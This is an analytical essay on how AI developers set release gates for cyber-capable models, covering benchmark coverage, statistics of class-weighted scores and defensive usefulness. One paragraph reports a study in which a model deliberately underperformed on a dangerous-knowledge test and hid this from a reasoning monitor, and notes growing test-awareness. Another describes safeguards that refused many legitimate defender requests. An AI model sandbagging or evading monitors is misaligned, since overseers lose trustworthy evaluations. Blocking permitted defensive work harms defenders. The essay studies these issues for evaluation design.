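In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which shows how a gate can work when benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model mostly saturated the internal and external benchmarks they had relied on, so they tested it on unknown flaws in real software.

Two of Anthropic's benchmarks still showed a large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In one, models try to turn flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The other uses a five-level scale to grade the worst crash a model can cause, across about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached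 the fifth level, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

Both benchmarks mainly measure what a model can do with crashes and memory corruption. Their results justified caution, because an attacker needs to exploit only one kind of flaw. The results did not show how well Mythos Preview found missing access checks, but the release decision didn't require that information.

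Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Defenders had at most five months before the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to matching it. In their April essay, Schneier and Lie called the restriction evidence of seriousness but objected that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. They proposed independent audits, mandatory publication of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic researchers. Aggregate figures would have answered their question about false alarms, but only figures for each vulnerability class would show which flaws the model misses.

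Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that models of this class had reached a threshold where they pose significant risks. With this kind of gate, a developer has to decide which tasks to block as well as which models, so vulnerability classes matter more than they do in a single decision to release or withhold a model.

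### What the test suites cover

CyberGym, a public suite that appears in many launch announcements, gives a model the description of a known flaw and asks for an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the fixed one. The flaws come from Google's fuzzing of open-source projects, so nearly all are memory errors that a sanitizer can detect, and the suite doesn't test whether a model can find a missing ownership check.

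For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two older suites, CVE-Bench and an internal set of hacking puzzles, because its models had saturated them. The main replacements focus on exploitation. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the fix for it, then earns credit for up to 16 steps towards running its own code. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

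Part of that score probably reflects memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. Scores on the two versions aren't fully comparable, because the public score averages partial progress over the best of five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of code execution.

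ExploitGym covers more software but also starts from known flaws. The model gets a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, and must use the flaw to run code on a target and retrieve a secret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, scored 48.5%, so the suite can still distinguish stronger models.

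The security company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, which gives models goals to reach on current products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra reached 86 of 226 goals, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the suites by the kinds of flaw that can earn credit.

| Suite | Flaws that can earn credit | Test of success | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
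| ExploitBench | Known V8 flaws that lead to memory corruption | Steps towards running code | 100%, saturated |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | The same, disclosed June–August 2026 | Running code | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in C and C++ programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Running code through the intended flaw | 48.5% |
| Anthropic's crash benchmark | Flaws that crash a program | Severity of the worst crash | Ten targets at the top level in April |
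| Sandbox Bench | Any flaw that exposes the secret in 22 runtimes, file parsers and network proxies | Recovering the secret | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Any flaw that achieves the goal | Reaching the goal | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy | Any flaw that opens a way into the network | Breaking in | 12 of 12, saturated |

OpenAI also uses SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what 262 compiled programs do. Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts. This skill helps attackers study software without its source code, but SRE-Bench doesn't score vulnerability classes.

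SEC-bench Pro comes closer to testing discovery, with 183 known flaws in two JavaScript engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader often couldn't identify which faulty code had caused a crash, which limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI added an agent that checks whether fixing the intended code stops the crash. Without such a check, a benchmark can reject valid findings or credit a model with a flaw it didn't find, much as wrong labels distort tests on isolated functions.

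The suites that accept any route to a goal can detect logic flaws. In FrontierCyber, Astra found that an app on a current phone could change or delete text messages although it had permission only to read them. No crash-based suite would have counted this access-control flaw, which is like the transfer service's missing ownership check. But a model that reaches a goal through a memory bug does not need to find a logic flaw, so the result shows that one route worked and does not measure recall for the others.

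Missing ownership checks are so easy to exploit that most of the danger lies in a model's ability to find them. Exploitation suites also fail to measure this ability when they give the model a known flaw.

### A hidden rise and an uninformative zero

A total score weights each class by its number of tasks. If class *k* has *nₖ* of the *N* tasks and the model's success rate on it changes by Δ*rₖ*, then

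change in total = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*) × Δ*rₖ*

Claude models went from finding one of Anthropic's 21 old logic bugs to finding 15 in about 14 months. If those bugs were part of a 400-task suite, the 14 additional bugs found would raise the overall success rate by 3.5 percentage points, while the success rate on logic bugs would rise from 5% to 71%.

That rise could easily pass for noise. If the older and newer models each solved 303 of the other 379 tasks, the total score would rise from 76% to 79.5%. That increase is within the 95% margin of error, which is about four points for a score of 76% on 400 independent tasks. If the newer model also solved 14 fewer of the other tasks, the total wouldn't change. Improvement on logic bugs can't affect the score of a suite that contains none.

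Giving every class equal weight would help. With five classes, the rise in logic bugs would move the average by about 13 points. But someone must then choose the classes, and uncertainty in the smallest class's result would carry over into the average.

Small classes also make failures hard to interpret. If a model succeeds on each task with probability *p*, it fails all *n* independent tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with a complete failure at 95% confidence:

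upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 21 tasks in a suite, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 13%. It would have to fail all the tasks in a 299-task suite to bring that bound below 1%. Even a 1% success rate could matter to an attacker who searches thousands of programs or repeats one search many times. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% if the attempts are independent.

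Tasks from the same program are less informative than the formula assumes. Anthropic's 21 logic bugs come from four libraries. In the extreme case, where a model finds either all the bugs in a library or none of them, the 21 bugs would amount to only four independent tests, and the bound would rise to 53%.

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of FrontierCyber's seven Elite challenges, but with so few challenges, each model's true success rate could be as high as 35%. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions are imperfect. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. A model might therefore solve an Elite challenge before it has mastered the lower levels.

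Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts got a different result. They gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel, both well defended, let it run up to 64 subagents, and offered no ideas. It found previously unknown flaws in both and built working exploits. Astra needed 29 hours for the browser on a build that lacked some protections and another 12 on the official release. The two results are compatible because the targets and working conditions differed, but a gate based only on Irregular's result would have underestimated the model.

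A model can also score zero because it didn't try. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong. The experiment shows that Astra can do this when instructed, but not that it does so unprompted. Still, Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Refusals can lower a score too. OpenAI counts them as successes in its biology tests to get a cautious upper estimate, and a release gate for cyber capabilities could do the same.

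### Four ways to set the gate

Gating on the total is practical because the total uses every task, which makes it less noisy than the score for any single class. A company can also compare totals across models without arguing over how to classify each flaw. But as in the 400-task example, whoever assembles the suite decides, perhaps unintentionally, which improvements can trigger the gate.

A company could instead restrict a model as soon as its success on any one class passes a limit. This fits how attackers work, since they can choose the flaws their model finds best. But memory-safety bugs would probably trigger this gate for every strong model. Further progress on race conditions or access control would then not change the result, even though it might call for different safeguards. Testing several classes also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of five classes has an independent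 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23%.

A release gate based on harm works better with particular scenarios than with a single most harmful class, because no class is the most harmful everywhere. An out-of-bounds write in a rarely used image viewer may matter less than a missing ownership check at a bank. An error in the design of a widely used protocol could affect every program that follows it, yet protocol design is among the least tested classes. OpenAI's threat model includes self-spreading attacks on widely deployed software, disruption of industrial control systems, and intrusions into the financial system that cost billions. Evaluators could test the classes that would make each scenario possible.

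Testing whether a model can find new vulnerabilities in real software matches OpenAI's first condition most closely. The model can't have memorized the answers, and a confirmed attack on a current product is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test. But this test doesn't measure recall, so evaluators can't set a meaningful pass mark. The result depends on how much time and money they spend, and once developers fix what one model found, the next model gets a different test. Evaluators must also withhold details until the vulnerabilities are fixed, so outsiders can't check the evidence when the company decides whether to release the model.

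If a model finds a vulnerability in real software, that is enough to justify restrictions, whatever the vulnerability's class. A failure to find one is weak grounds for lifting restrictions, and so is a low score on a suite with few tasks in some classes. To show that a model is safe to release without cyber safeguards, a company needs tests on software with known vulnerabilities, enough tasks in each relevant class, and an upper bound on the model's success rate in each class.

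### Memory bugs as a proxy

Testing every class properly would be expensive, and memory-safety bugs are easy to verify and common in critical software, so there is a serious case for relying on them. Carlini and colleagues also write that Mythos Preview's cyber skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, rather than from training specifically for those skills. If the same improvements help with every class, a rise in memory-safety scores should indicate a rise in scores on other classes. Blind scores on Anthropic's logic bugs did rise during the same period.

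Memory-safety scores are a less convincing proxy when comparing particular models, since Mythos is very strong on memory bugs but did poorly on missing access checks. A developer could also train a model on access control or cryptography alone, which would make it more dangerous without raising its memory-safety score much. Memory-safety tests are therefore adequate for triggering a gate on general models like those Anthropic and OpenAI now release, but a low score doesn't show that a model is harmless, because it may still be able to find other classes of vulnerability.

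The logic-bug tests would be more useful if companies ran them both blind and informed. In a blind test the model gets only the code, which simulates an attack by an outsider. An informed test also tells the model which rule to check, as a former employee or a criminal who knows banking could. Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many of the 21 logic bugs by code review when it had the rule, so a company that ran only the blind test would have underestimated what a knowledgeable attacker could do with the model.

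Comparing the informed and blind scores is useful even though running both evaluations costs more and the informed score is already too near its maximum to separate Mythos 5 from a stronger model. The informed score shows what an expert could achieve with the model now, and the blind score can still show how fast the need for that expert is shrinking.

### Claims about defensive usefulness

If a model really can't find missing ownership checks, it gives attackers no help with them, but a bank that relies on it to review code will keep those flaws. One test can inform both judgements, but an assessment of attack risk should use the upper end of the confidence interval for the detection rate, and an assessment of defensive value should use the lower end.

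Mythos 5.2 found 15 of 21 logic bugs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 89% for its success rate. Someone assessing misuse should plan for a model that finds 89% of such bugs, while someone deciding whether to trust its reviews should count on only 48%. If a model finds none of 21 bugs, a misuse assessment should still allow for a success rate of 13%, but a defender should assume the model won't help. A score based on the best of five attempts suits a misuse gate because attackers can try again, but it overstates how well a model will do if a company runs it once on each code change.

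Endor Labs points out that the benchmark results Anthropic highlighted when it launched Fable 5 (Firefox, crash, CyberGym and CyScenarioBench) mostly concern attack. In Endor Labs' own test, where an agent had to fix vulnerabilities without breaking the program, Fable 5 produced working code in 59.8% of cases but secure code in only 19.0%. Endor Labs sells code-security tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need help, and Fable 5's cyber safeguards may have interfered with some tasks. The result is still a good reason not to present exploitation scores as evidence of repair skills.

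Safeguards also limit how much of a model's capability defenders can use. In August, many defenders faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme loosens these limits for approved defenders. With the programme's Daybreak Blue tier, Astra completed 92% of requests to write a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% under the default safeguards.

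That restriction makes the model harder to misuse, but it also removes a good way to confirm a finding. Defenders without special access may get more reports they can't verify, and overloaded maintainers increasingly want a reproducible demonstration. The problem is worst for small projects that don't have the staff to test reports by hand.

OpenAI reports that Astra completed 100% of the vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching tasks with Daybreak Blue. The company designed this test to check that safeguards don't obstruct legitimate work, so the result doesn't show that Astra finds every vulnerability or patches each one correctly. A useful claim for defenders would give recall and precision for each vulnerability class, in the version of the model they can use, and the share of its patches that fully remove the flaw.
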